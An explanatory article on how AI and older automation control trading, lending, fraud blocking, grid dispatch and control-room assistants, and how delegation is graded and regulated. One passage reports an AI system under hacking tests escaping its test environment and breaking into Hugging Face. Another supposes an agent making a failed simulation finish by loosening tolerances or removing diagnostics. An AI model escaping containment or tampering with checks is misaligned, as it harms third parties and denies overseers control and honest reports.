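# Automated control of financial, energy and scientific systems by AI, and how it is governed

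## What it means for an AI system to control something

Automated control is the use of a machine to run a process without a person making each adjustment. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a human used to do. Thermostats, autopilots and steam turbine governors all fit this definition, and none of them needs artificial intelligence (AI). However, AI systems now make some of the decisions about moving money, running power plants and choosing a laboratory's next experiment. Governance here means the laws, regulations, company procedures and engineering that determine what such a system may do and who is responsible for any harm if it goes wrong.

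How much an AI system controls is hard to judge from how people describe it. A bank can advertise that AI runs its trading when the software only ranks ideas for a trader. A utility can label a program "decision support" even though no operator has overruled its output in years. Comparing such cases requires breaking control into parts and identifying who or what holds each one.

### A loop with four parts

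Engineers think of control as a closed loop: a system acts, measures the result and uses the measurement to choose its next action. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, write the loop in the notation of control theory. Slightly simplified, it comes to two lines:

dx/dt = f(x, u, w), with y = h(x, w)

u(t) = π(I(t − τ); α, θ, ζ)

The first line describes the world, where x is the state of the process (such as the temperature of a room), u is the controller's action, w is any outside disturbance (such as an open window), and y represents the sensor readings. The second line describes the controller, which uses a rule π to turn the information I it had a moment τ ago into an action. The symbol α selects one rule from a family, θ represents the rule's adjustable settings, and ζ is the goal.

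These lines show three parts of control. A person or system sets the objective, ζ. Then π determines the action, u, which is carried out through a circuit breaker, a robot arm or an order sent to an exchange. What an AI system can carry out depends more on its connections than on its intelligence. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the tools, permissions and other systems within an agent's reach its "action space".

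The remaining part is the ability to stop the loop, which has no symbol of its own in Eslami and Yu's notation. A human's message is one more input to the rule, alongside the sensor readings. A stop that works only if the controller responds to it properly is weak, so the power to stop has to sit outside the rule. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) bases its definition of autonomy entirely on this point. A system may run for months without help and still count as delegated, as long as someone keeps a working authority to revoke or override its goals. If nobody does, the system is autonomous, even if a person wrote all its goals at the start.

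### Four degrees of delegation

The practice of grading automation by how much it leaves to the person goes back to research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how operators and computers could share control of remote vehicles, their arms and their sensors. Their well-known scale has ten levels. At the first, the computer gives no help. Over the next three, it lists options, then narrows them down, then suggests one. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the person agrees, and at the sixth, it does so unless the person objects within a set time. At the seventh, it acts and then reports to the person. At the eighth, it reports only on request, and at the ninth, only when its own program calls for a report. At the tenth, it acts without involving the person.

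A single scale of automation hides differences between the parts of a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each function can be automated to a different level. A control room, for example, may automate its measurements completely and its switching hardly at all. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets this model beside computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that a high level of automation can go together with a high level of human control, a possibility that is easy to overlook on a scale running from "human" to "computer".

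For finance, energy and research, four degrees are enough.

- Advice: the AI recommends, and a person decides and acts.
- Approval: the AI proposes an action that goes ahead only after a person consents. Engineers often call this "human in the loop".
- Supervision: the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, the "human on the loop".
- Unsupervised action: the AI acts and nobody is watching in time to change the outcome.

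If a person falls asleep, a system that needs their approval will not act, but a system they only supervise will. The step on the 1978 scale that gives a person a limited time to object is therefore a form of supervision. Supervision is real only if the person has time to intervene. An engineer watching a screen may be supervising a process that drifts over an hour, but cannot supervise one that can fail in a tenth of a second.

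Popular labels are looser than this. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for personal AI agents, applies "human on the loop" to an agent that makes routine decisions itself while people step in at a few chosen checkpoints, which mixes supervision with approval. The proposal also usefully notes that one agent can have different degrees of autonomy in different domains. For example, a firm might let an agent pay small invoices unsupervised but require approval for large ones, so calling its payments "autonomous" would be accurate only for the small ones.

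"Fully autonomous" can describe agents over which nobody keeps authority, or agents that act at length without anyone watching closely enough to intervene in time. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, repeats an earlier judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which is defensible in the first sense but wrong in the second. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and no human had directed each step. OpenAI kept its authority over the system throughout but did not use it in time.

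### Kinds of automation and AI

The degree of delegation says nothing about what sort of machinery is inside. Five sorts matter.

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that a person wrote in full, such as opening a valve when the pressure passes a set value. In mathematical optimisation, people write down a quantity to minimise, such as cost, and a list of constraints, and a solver searches for the best values that satisfy them. People don't specify the answer itself, only everything that determines it, and an engineer can check the answer against the constraints.

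In predictive machine learning, a program adjusts a model's settings until the model's outputs closely match past cases. The model then estimates new cases, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the chance that a borrower will default. A prediction has an effect only when a person or another program acts on it.

Reinforcement learning produces actions directly. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator first, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to increase the total reward it can expect. People define the reward but not the rule, which is useful when good behaviour is easier to score than to describe. However, Eslami and Yu note that classical reinforcement learning often lacks explicit guarantees of stability and safety.

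The newest type is the AI agent built on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. On its own, the model only turns text into text. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) does not count such a model as an agent if it keeps no memory and pursues no goal from one exchange to the next. Developers make an agent by wrapping the model in software that repeatedly gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. This software also holds the passwords, so the same model that gives advice in a chat window can, without being retrained, operate a trading account or a laboratory's job queue once it has the credentials.

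It is disputed which of these systems count as AI under European law. The EU's AI Act applies to machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret that definition. According to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, the guidelines exclude systems that execute rules defined solely by people, basic data processing and classical heuristics (rule-of-thumb search methods). Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, adds that they exclude tools for improving mathematical optimisation, even some that use machine learning to speed up a solver, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Lenders often use regression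 to judge credit risk, so the exclusion could cover programs that affect many people. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), by the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, objects that logistic regression plainly meets the Act's own definition.

However the dispute over regression is resolved, a program can determine who gets a loan or which power plant runs without being an "AI system" as the Commission interprets the term. Whether a system is AI is a separate question from whether it is in control. Much of the automation in finance, energy and science is old, effective and not AI by this standard.

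### Autonomy over goals and autonomy over means

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, list three features that agentic AI adds to a language model. The person or firm using the AI sets its goal, but the AI chooses the means and can change them as new information comes in. It can use tools and recruit other AIs as assistants. It also acts directly on outside systems, for instance by making payments. They distinguish "goal autonomy", the power to set the goal, from "solution autonomy", the power to decide how to reach it. On their account, only the human has goal autonomy, and the human grants solution autonomy to the AI.

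An AI system can do damage even when people set its goal and it chooses only the means. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It can read the error logs, change the configuration and resubmit the run. It might get the job to finish by loosening the numerical tolerance or by removing the diagnostic that revealed the trouble. Either change would meet the stated goal, but it may also hide what the scientists needed to know. He interprets the Hugging Face break-in the same way, as a case where the system kept pursuing the objective OpenAI had given it after the barrier meant to contain it had failed.

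Whether something is a goal or a means also depends on the level of description. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates a mission from the goals that serve it and notes that different sets of goals can achieve the same mission. An agent given the mission "keep the building comfortable at low cost" has to set smaller goals, such as "pre-cool the third floor before noon". The owner sees these smaller goals as means, but for the third floor's occupants, whom nobody consulted, the goal has changed.

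Eslami and Yu classify systems more finely, by what a system may alter while it is running. At the first level everything is fixed. At the second, the system adjusts its own settings and accumulates memory. At the third it switches among ready-made strategies or tools, at the fourth it rearranges how its components connect, and at the fifth it revises the objective itself. They use "autonomy" for acting without intervention under a fixed rule and "agency" for the power to change the rule, so a device can be completely autonomous and have no agency. The levels have practical consequences for safety. Engineers have long had stability tests for a controller that adapts slowly and for one that switches occasionally, but a controller that adapts, switches and responds with a delay all at once can become unstable even if each behavior alone would be harmless.

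The fifth level conflicts only partly with the view of Reed and colleagues that only humans have autonomy over goals. In Eslami and Yu's model, the system can move among objectives, but its designers fix the set of objectives in advance. "A human set the goal" therefore sometimes means "a human set the range of permissible goals", and a wide range leaves much of the choice to the system.

### Four hard cases

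A thermostat closes the loop and usually runs with nobody watching, so of the four degrees of control, it falls under unsupervised action. It is harmless because the householder sets the objective and can change it at any moment, and the designer chose the action in advance as a fixed rule. The machine only carries it out. A simple thermostat also fails the test of agency adopted in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. If the thermostat's wires were swapped so that "heat" cooled the room, it would keep calling for heat as the room froze.

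A trading program with a fixed rule, such as selling a share when it falls five per cent below yesterday's close, is no more sophisticated than the thermostat and sits on the same first level. The firm sets the objective and wrote the choice into the rule. But the program is harder to stop in time. It can send its orders before a person has noticed the fall, and those orders may push the price down and set off other firms' rules. The firm can switch the program off, but by the time anyone does, the trades have happened. So a simple system that acts fast can leave people with less control than a sophisticated one that works slowly.

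The next case is a demand forecast that is formally only advice, but which a grid operator always follows. Reed and colleagues observe that where AI only analyses and presents information, regulatory responsibility stays where it was, because a human makes the final decision, at least in theory. In practice the model's forecast determines the action, though the operator still carries it out and can decline. The model's training may also determine part of the objective. Developers commonly train forecasting models to minimise average error, counting a forecast that is too low the same as one that is too high by the same amount. A grid operator may fear a shortage far more than a surplus, and if she never adjusts the forecast, her decisions follow the training measure instead of her own priorities. Her perfect agreement doesn't prove any of this, because a careful operator with a very good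 forecast would also follow it every day, and would act differently only when it was badly wrong.

The last case is an agent whose approver never refuses. The formal degree is approval, but the agent chooses every action, and each one goes through after a click. Reed and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and treat it as a clear risk. Better intentions will not fix some of its causes, such as misplaced trust. The human still has some control, because actions stop going through if the approver goes home, and the agent can act no faster than a person can click. This slows mistakes but does not make them less likely.

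| Case | Sets the objective | Chooses the action | Carries it out | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Householder | Designer, by a fixed rule | Machine | Householder, with time to spare |
| Fixed-rule trading program | Firm | Firm, by a fixed rule | Machine | Firm, often too late |
| Forecast always followed | Operator, and in part the model's training measure | Model, in practice | Operator | Operator |
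| Agent whose approver never refuses | Deployer (the firm using it) | Agent | Agent, after a click | Approver, who never does |

### Why finance, energy and research

The three sectors differ in the factors that made these cases turn out differently, including speed. Automated trading can run far faster than people can react, a power grid must balance supply and demand from second to second, and many experiments take hours or days, which leaves time to look at one result before starting the next experiment.

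Financial, energy and scientific systems also differ in how tightly their parts are connected. Traders react to the same prices, and a disturbance on an electricity network affects everything connected to it, so one participant's error becomes a problem for the others. Laboratories are mostly separate, and a spoiled experiment in one seldom disrupts work in another, although a false result can spread widely once someone publishes it.

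Financial, energy and scientific systems also differ in whether a mistake can be undone. A firm can reverse a bad trade by making the opposite one, at a loss. Engineers can restore power after a blackout, but the time people spent without it is lost. A laboratory can't recover a used-up sample, though it can often make another. DeBardeleben argues that the scrutiny needed to trust a system should scale with what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. On that view, an assistant that only reads and summarises logs needs little scrutiny, while an agent with the credentials to alter a simulation's inputs and submit the job needs much more.

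## What AI decides in finance

For decades, financial firms have let programs decide how to carry out trades. Programs also refuse card payments and grant loans without a person reviewing each case. The same firms are much more cautious with AI agents built on language models, especially when the agent would choose what to buy or send money out of an account. People often confuse these two kinds of system in public discussion, citing statistics about old trading software as evidence that AI "runs" the markets.

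### Selling a million shares

An execution algorithm is a program that splits a large order into small ones and chooses the size, timing and venue of each. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares in a company. The shares trade at $50, and about ten million change hands on a normal day. If the fund offered its whole block at once, it would soon run out of buyers willing to pay $50 and have to accept lower and lower prices. If it sold slowly over a week, the price might fall in the meantime for unrelated reasons.

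The fund's trader first fills in the order with the share, the quantity and a deadline, such as the close of trading today. She sets a lowest acceptable price of $49 and limits the fund to 15% of the market's trading at any time. She also picks an urgency, often from a short menu such as low, medium or high, and may rule out some venues. The software then makes the remaining choices.

It starts with a schedule. The standard Almgren–Chriss model, slightly simplified, looks for the schedule that minimises

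Σ (η·nₖ² + λ·σ²·xₖ²)

Here nₖ is the number of shares the fund sells in period k, and xₖ is the number it holds afterwards. The symbol η measures how strongly the fund's own selling pushes the price down, σ is how much the price moves by itself, and λ is the fund's dislike of risk. The first term grows when the fund sells a lot at once, and the second grows when it holds on to its shares.

With only two periods, a morning and an afternoon, the fund sells in the afternoon whatever it still holds after the morning (x₁ = n₂), because it must hold nothing at the end. The sum becomes η·n₁² + (η + λσ²)·n₂², which is smallest when n₁/n₂ = 1 + λσ²/η. A fund that is indifferent to risk (λ = 0) sells 500,000 shares in each half of the day. If λσ² equals η, it sells twice as many in the morning, about 667,000 against 333,000. The "urgency" on the trader's menu is λ. The software estimates σ and η from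 past trading, and it usually also adjusts the schedule to a forecast of the day's volume, because markets tend to be busiest near the open and the close.

A real schedule has many more periods. Suppose it allots 60,000 shares to the half hour starting at 11:00. The software might split these into 200 orders of around 300 shares, varying the sizes so that other traders can't easily spot a large seller. For each order, it can ask for $50.01 and wait, or accept $50.00 from a buyer already offering that price. Waiting may earn an extra cent a share but may also leave the order unsold, so software that has fallen behind schedule takes the lower price.

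The program also chooses a venue, since the same share trades on several exchanges and in "dark pools", private venues that don't display orders before they trade. A component called a smart order router compares the price, the fees and the chance of finding a buyer at each. A dark pool hides the fund's intentions but may have no buyer. The program gets the result of each order in a fraction of a second and uses it to help choose the next one, which makes this a closed loop. It can sell faster if the market gets busier, and it stops if the price falls below $49.

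After the day's trading, the trader compares the average sale price with the price when she placed the order. An average of $49.94 would mean that selling cost the fund six cents a share, or $60,000 on a $50 million sale.

People decided to sell and set the amount, deadline, worst acceptable price and urgency. The program then made the thousands of small decisions needed to carry out the order. The trader supervises the order as a whole, since it takes hours and she can slow it down or cancel it, but the program trades each slice unsupervised because it is over before she could react. This is tolerable largely because a bad slice involves only a few hundred shares.

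### Market making, and the old and new kinds of algorithm

A market maker's software takes the other side of many of those slices. A market maker is a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. Its software might bid $49.99 and ask $50.01. If a run of sellers leaves the firm with more shares than it wants, the software lowers both prices by a cent, which attracts buyers and puts off further sellers. People set the maximum holding and the loss at which trading must stop, but the software sets every price and revises them too often for anyone to approve each change.

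Both programs can work without machine learning, using written rules and optimisation, which were widely used long before chatbots. Machine learning can improve parts of them. A predictive model can forecast the day's trading volume. Once a person has decided to sell, a program can use reinforcement learning to choose between waiting and selling now, with the price it obtains as its reward.

A language-model agent could take over that earlier decision. Given the goal "reduce our exposure to carmakers", it could read company reports, work out which holdings count, choose how many shares to sell and run the execution algorithm as one of its tools. Estimates that computers handle most trading on the large stock exchanges refer to execution algorithms and market makers, so they don't show how many firms have let an agent make these decisions.

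### Choosing what to own

The Financial Times reported on 13 November 2026 that several of the largest firms (JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater) do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This most plausibly refers to the decision to buy or sell, since programs at large banks almost certainly choose the time or price of some trades.

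The line between a forecast and a decision is blurred in quantitative funds, which have long used formulas to turn statistical forecasts into holdings. In the simplest textbook case, with one risky asset and cash, the fund puts a fraction w = μ/(γσ²) of its money into the asset, where μ is the expected return above that on cash, σ is the volatility and γ is the fund's aversion to risk. With μ at 4%, σ at 20% and γ at 2, the fund invests half its money. If the forecasting model raises μ to 5%, the fraction rises to 62.5%, without anyone needing to form an opinion about the asset that day. The people at the fund chose γ, the data, the model and the risk limits, and they connected the forecast to the formula that turns it into a decision.

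People also delegated investment decisions to fund managers before computers existed. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, discussed AI agents in a speech on 11 November 2026. *AI In Financial Services* (2026), from the legal directory Legal 500, summarises his argument that neither delegation nor the risk that the delegate's aims differ from the client's is new.

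Private investors mostly use AI for advice. Four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used it to help with investing, according to figures from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, reported in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A general-purpose chatbot that only answers questions doesn't place the order, but a beginner may have no view of their own to compare with its answer. They are then in much the same position as the grid operator who always follows the forecast.

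### Loans and blocked payments

In lending and fraud control, programs decide whether a transaction happens. A lender's model uses the application and the applicant's credit history to estimate the probability p that the borrower will default. Suppose the lender earns £600 on a loan that is repaid and loses £6,000 on one that defaults. Lending is profitable on average when 600(1 − p) is greater than 6,000p, or when p is below about 9.1%. Managers might therefore set the program to approve applicants below 7%, refuse those above 12% and send the rest to a human underwriter. The program acts unsupervised on the applications it approves or refuses, because the applicant has an answer before anyone at the lender has seen the file, while the underwriter uses the score as advice on the rest.

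The managers set the cut-offs, but the model determines which side of them an applicant falls on. If a new version moves someone from 6% to 13%, the outcome changes just as it would if the managers had changed the policy. The lender may also never learn that the new version was wrong, because it sees defaults among the people it accepted but not the repayments that the people it refused would have made.

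Fraud blocking leaves even less time for a person to step in. When someone pays by card, a model scores the payment while the customer waits, and a program declines it if the score passes a threshold. Fraud is rare, so even an accurate model blocks many honest customers. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine payments will stop 900 fraudulent payments and 4,995 genuine ones in every million. About 85% of the payments it blocks are therefore genuine. A bank accepts this because a genuine customer can usually confirm the purchase and try again, whereas stolen money may be impossible to recover.

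It is hard to say how many firms let AI block payments. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's ‘connective tissue’* reports a 2026 survey of more than 1,500 senior executives by Finastra, which sells software to banks. In that survey, 71% were running or piloting AI for "risk management and fraud detection". The figure combines pilots with live systems and doesn't distinguish models that block payments from those that flag them for an investigator.

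### How many firms let agents act

The best public figures on AI agents in finance are British. They come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. According to *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), by the technology news site DIGIT, 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

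| Kind of agent in the survey | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms | Nearest degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | 84 | Advice |
| Executes actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 | Supervision or unsupervised action |
| Conditional autonomy: certain actions need human approval | 22% | 23 | Approval for those actions only |
| Broad autonomy: initiates and executes actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 | Supervision or unsupervised action |

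The 46% deserves at least as much attention as the 2% that made the headlines, which amounts to about two firms. An agent that follows predefined rules has less freedom than a broadly autonomous one, but it may well act with nobody watching. These categories mainly measure how much freedom an agent has, so they don't show how many agents a person could stop in time.

The survey also counts each firm once, whatever its size. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material. Two firms with broadly autonomous agents could therefore be two start-ups or two of the country's largest banks. Generative AI made up 56% of reported systems, but a coding assistant and a credit model each count as one system.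 The most common agents help with office productivity and coding. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers, or 34% including planned deployments.

Far fewer firms use agents for trading or payments. Even counting plans for the next year, no more than 9% expected to use them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The question covered only agents, not the execution algorithms and credit scores that have long been used to automate trading and lending.

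Comparisons with the previous survey need care. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. The matching 2% figure two years later is a coincidence, since it is the share of firms with a particular kind of agent rather than a share of all AI uses. Overall use of AI rose from 75% of respondents to 86%, but Legal 500 points out that both the respondents and the questions changed, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

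Differences between surveys of AI adoption can reflect who responded more than any change in adoption. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, while the regulators' latest figure at the time was 75%. The official survey included property businesses. Across the economy, large firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones, so the regulators' respondents were probably larger and keener on AI than average.

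Different uses of the word "autonomy" cause a bigger gap. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms had given the agents autonomy, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all financial firms, compared with the Bank's 2%. Both figures can be true if the Alliance counted any freedom to act and the Bank's category required a great deal of it.

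The widest survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, covered 628 institutions, vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions. Adoption was highest for classical machine learning (75%) and generative AI (71%). The law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, which apparently describes the same survey, reports that over half of firms were experimenting with AI agents but only about 21% had got past the pilot stage. Burges Salmon thinks the 21% are mainly financial technology companies whose products handle narrow, repetitive tasks and have regulatory rules and risk thresholds built in.

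### Agents that pay and move deposits

An agent's mistakes cost customers money most directly in payments. A customer might tell an agent to keep £2,000 in her current account and put the rest wherever it earns the most interest. The agent finds a balance of £10,000, compares savings rates and sends £8,000 to another bank. It checks again the next day. The customer set the goal and the £2,000 minimum, and the agent chose the bank, the amount and the timing. If her bank's app asks her to confirm each transfer, this is approval. If she has given the agent standing permission, it is unsupervised action, and she may learn about a transfer days later.

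The bank receives the agent's instruction as a message from software, and has to establish which system sent it, which customer that system represents and what the customer authorised it to do. The instruction may be genuine but mistaken, for instance if the agent has misread a temporary rate as a permanent one. A fraud model that looks for signs of a stolen password is not designed to catch that kind of error.

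British banks began preparing in 2025 to offer AI agents to retail customers. NatWest, Lloyds and Starling said they were working with the FCA ahead of trials, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), which described this as a major shift from using agents in the back office. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, expected the first consumer products to arrive "in earnest" early in 2026. In October 2026 she told a parliamentary committee that applications to the FCA's testing programmes had risen by about half in a year and included several pilots of agent-led payments, Legal 500 reports. The FCA also said that month that agents can already manage payments and investments and deal with other agents, but neither this statement nor the pilots show that agents are widely used.

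Larger numbers come from outside finance. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) describes a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders in which 21% of organisations let agents initiate financial transactions. That figure would include a manufacturer whose agent pays supplier invoices. Among the 6% of organisations that could monitor, detect and recover from agents' errors, 54% were willing to trust agents to act on financial transactions without prior human approval, against 33% of the rest. These two percentages measure willingness rather than practice, and EY notes that its comparisons show only correlation.

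The FPC reviewed autonomous AI in payments, trading and investment in November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Committee judged that the use of agents remains limited in systemically important functions, those whose failure could damage the wider financial system. It wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. It also noted that some institutions restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts, which may partly explain why agents move little money. Its main worry for the future is that many agents acting together could speed up deposit withdrawals and market swings.

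The Committee's judgement agrees with the survey, but the Bank of England produced both, so it is not a fully independent check. The judgement could also become outdated quickly. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which presents the Committee's views, says that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents showed how hard they are to control. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 study of how AI could change retail finance by 2030, describes firms as already moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Firms are probably moving in that direction, although advice is still the most common use. The Bank is not waiting for real cases before it studies agents that trade. Its Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets.

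### What firms gain, and what they don't publish

The strongest evidence of a benefit concerns algorithmic trading, the oldest of these technologies. The economists Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's move to automated price quotes in 2003, which made algorithmic trading easier. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, particularly for the shares of large companies. A narrower gap saves money for anyone who trades, including pension funds. Language models had no part in this saving.

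Most of the evidence on newer systems comes from firms' own reports. Respondents to the Bank's 2026 survey rated efficiency, automation and productivity as the largest current benefits. Computer Weekly cites research by Lloyds Banking Group in which 59% of financial institutions reported productivity gains from AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. These figures don't measure the size of the gains.

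In fraud detection, the US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion of cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. This is the department's own figure, and it doesn't show how much investigators would have recovered with their older methods. Rusu has cited the roughly £15 billion that financial crime costs the UK each year as a reason for the FCA to invest in AI, but that figure doesn't measure how much AI saves. A proper estimate for a bank would compare the fraud it prevents with the genuine payments it blocks, and banks rarely publish figures for the payments they block by mistake.

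Other gaps in the data make it hard to judge how much firms have handed over to AI. The surveys count firms or systems, so they don't show what share of trades, loans or payments AI decides, or the sums involved. They also don't separate execution algorithms that learn from those that follow fixed rules. Firms don't routinely publish how often traders override an algorithm or underwriters depart from a score. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether staff at the 80% of firms that use agents for "decision support" weigh the advice or always take it.

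## What AI decides in energy systems

Outsiders can learn more about how a grid allocates electricity than about how a bank approves a loan, because the operators of large grids publish the rules that determine which power plants run and at what price. People write those rules as mathematical optimisation problems, and AI mostly supplies forecasts used in solving them. AI acts more directly elsewhere in the energy system. For example, it can control a data centre's cooling plant, set a battery's offers to the market and schedule an electric car's charging.

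### How a grid chooses its power plants

An electricity network stores almost no energy in its wires, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Grid operators plan for this in stages, starting the day before with forecasts of hourly demand and of wind and solar output. Generators offer power at stated prices, and a market-clearing program picks the cheapest set of offers that meets demand without overloading the network. Owners of slow-starting plants use the result to decide whether to heat their boilers overnight.

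On the day itself, the operator repeats the calculation with newer forecasts, about every five minutes in many American markets. It then tells each plant how much to produce, an instruction called dispatch. A utility that owns all its local plants can run the same calculation using their costs instead of offers.

In its simplest form, the program has to

minimise Σ cᵢ·gᵢ

subject to Σ gᵢ = D, 0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ Gᵢ and |fₗ| ≤ Fₗ

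Here gᵢ is the output of plant i, cᵢ is the price of its power and Gᵢ is the most it can produce. D is the forecast demand, and fₗ is the flow on line l, which must not exceed Fₗ. Real programs add the cost of starting a plant, a margin of spare capacity and a requirement that the grid keep working after the sudden loss of any single large line or plant.

Suppose a town can buy electricity from two plants. Plant A is far away, charges $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and can produce 600 megawatts (MW), but the line from it can carry only 400 MW. Plant B is in the town, charges $60 per MWh and can produce 300 MW. The table gives the cheapest dispatch for two levels of demand.

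| | Demand of 380 MW | Demand of 430 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 380 MW | 400 MW |
| Plant B | Off | 30 MW |
| Cost per hour | $7,600 | $9,800 |
| Cost of one more MWh in the town | $20 | $60 |

Many American markets use the last row as the local price. Demand is only 13% higher in the second column, but the price triples, because the line is full and any further power has to come from Plant B.

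Now suppose a machine-learning model forecasts demand of 380 MW, but actual demand is 430 MW. Plant B is cold and needs two hours to start. Plant A can raise its output by 20 MW before the line is full, which leaves the town 30 MW short. If the operator has paid for a battery in the town to stand by, the battery can cover the gap until Plant B is ready. Otherwise the operator has to cut supply to some customers, and people decide in advance which ones.

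The published rule, not the model, kept Plant B off, and anyone with the same inputs could repeat the calculation and get the same answer. But the calculation used the 380 MW forecast as if it were exact, so an error in the forecast carried through to the dispatch.

Operators hold reserves because they expect such errors. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 MW, demand will exceed the forecast by more than 50 MW about 2.3% of the time. An operator who accepts that risk needs 50 MW of reserve. A better model, with errors that have a standard deviation of 15 MW, would give the same protection with 30 MW of reserve, so the town would pay for less idle capacity. This reduction in reserves is a large part of the benefit of AI forecasting to a grid.

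### The seconds between instructions

A five-minute dispatch is too slow to deal with a power plant that fails without warning. When supply falls short, the grid's spinning generators slow down slightly, and its frequency drops below the normal 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America. A controller called a governor, fitted to each of many plants, responds to the drop with a fixed formula:

ΔP = −(P/R) × (Δf/f₀)

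P is the plant's capacity, Δf is the change in frequency, f₀ is the normal frequency, and R is a setting that engineers choose, often 5%. If the frequency falls from 60 to 59.9 hertz, a 600 MW plant with spare capacity raises its output by 20 MW. A central program then sends corrections to selected plants every few seconds until the frequency is back to normal.

Protective relays react even faster and can detect and disconnect a damaged line in about a tenth of a second. These devices all act without supervision and don't need AI to do so.

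Grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, according to *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, an article from the American research institute RAND. Automatic fault isolation is much older than the current interest in AI. In 2014, the US Department of Energy reported on utilities whose automated switches located a fault, cut off the damaged section and restored power to everyone else. The switches reduced the number of customers who lost power in an outage by up to 45%.

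### Assistants in the control room

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States transmission network has about 140 primary and backup control centres, which receive data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. No operator can read all of this data, so several groups have built language-model assistants to help. Whether such an assistant controls anything depends on its connection to the software operators use to open and close circuit breakers.

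GridMind, a research system from Argonne National Laboratory, lets an engineer ask questions about a grid in ordinary language. Its language model leaves the calculation to conventional solvers, which find the cheapest dispatch or test what would happen if a line failed, and then explains the results. Its developers evaluated it in 2025 on standard test networks, which exist only as data, so it had no real equipment to control there.

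Choi and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, introduce eGridGPT, an assistant designed to advise grid operators under human oversight. They combine it with a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the grid on which operators can try out an action before taking it. They also discuss using generative AI to link an alarm to the actions available to the operator. They list invented answers, cybersecurity and data privacy among the problems that developers must solve first.

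The assistant closest to live operations is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid. *Here, at last* (2026), a DISTRIBUTECH conference announcement, describes how CAISO worked with the software company OATI to add "generative and agentic AI functionality" to its outage management system. The system tracks lines and plants that are out of service, often for planned repairs, and CAISO's operators spend many hours reviewing its information.

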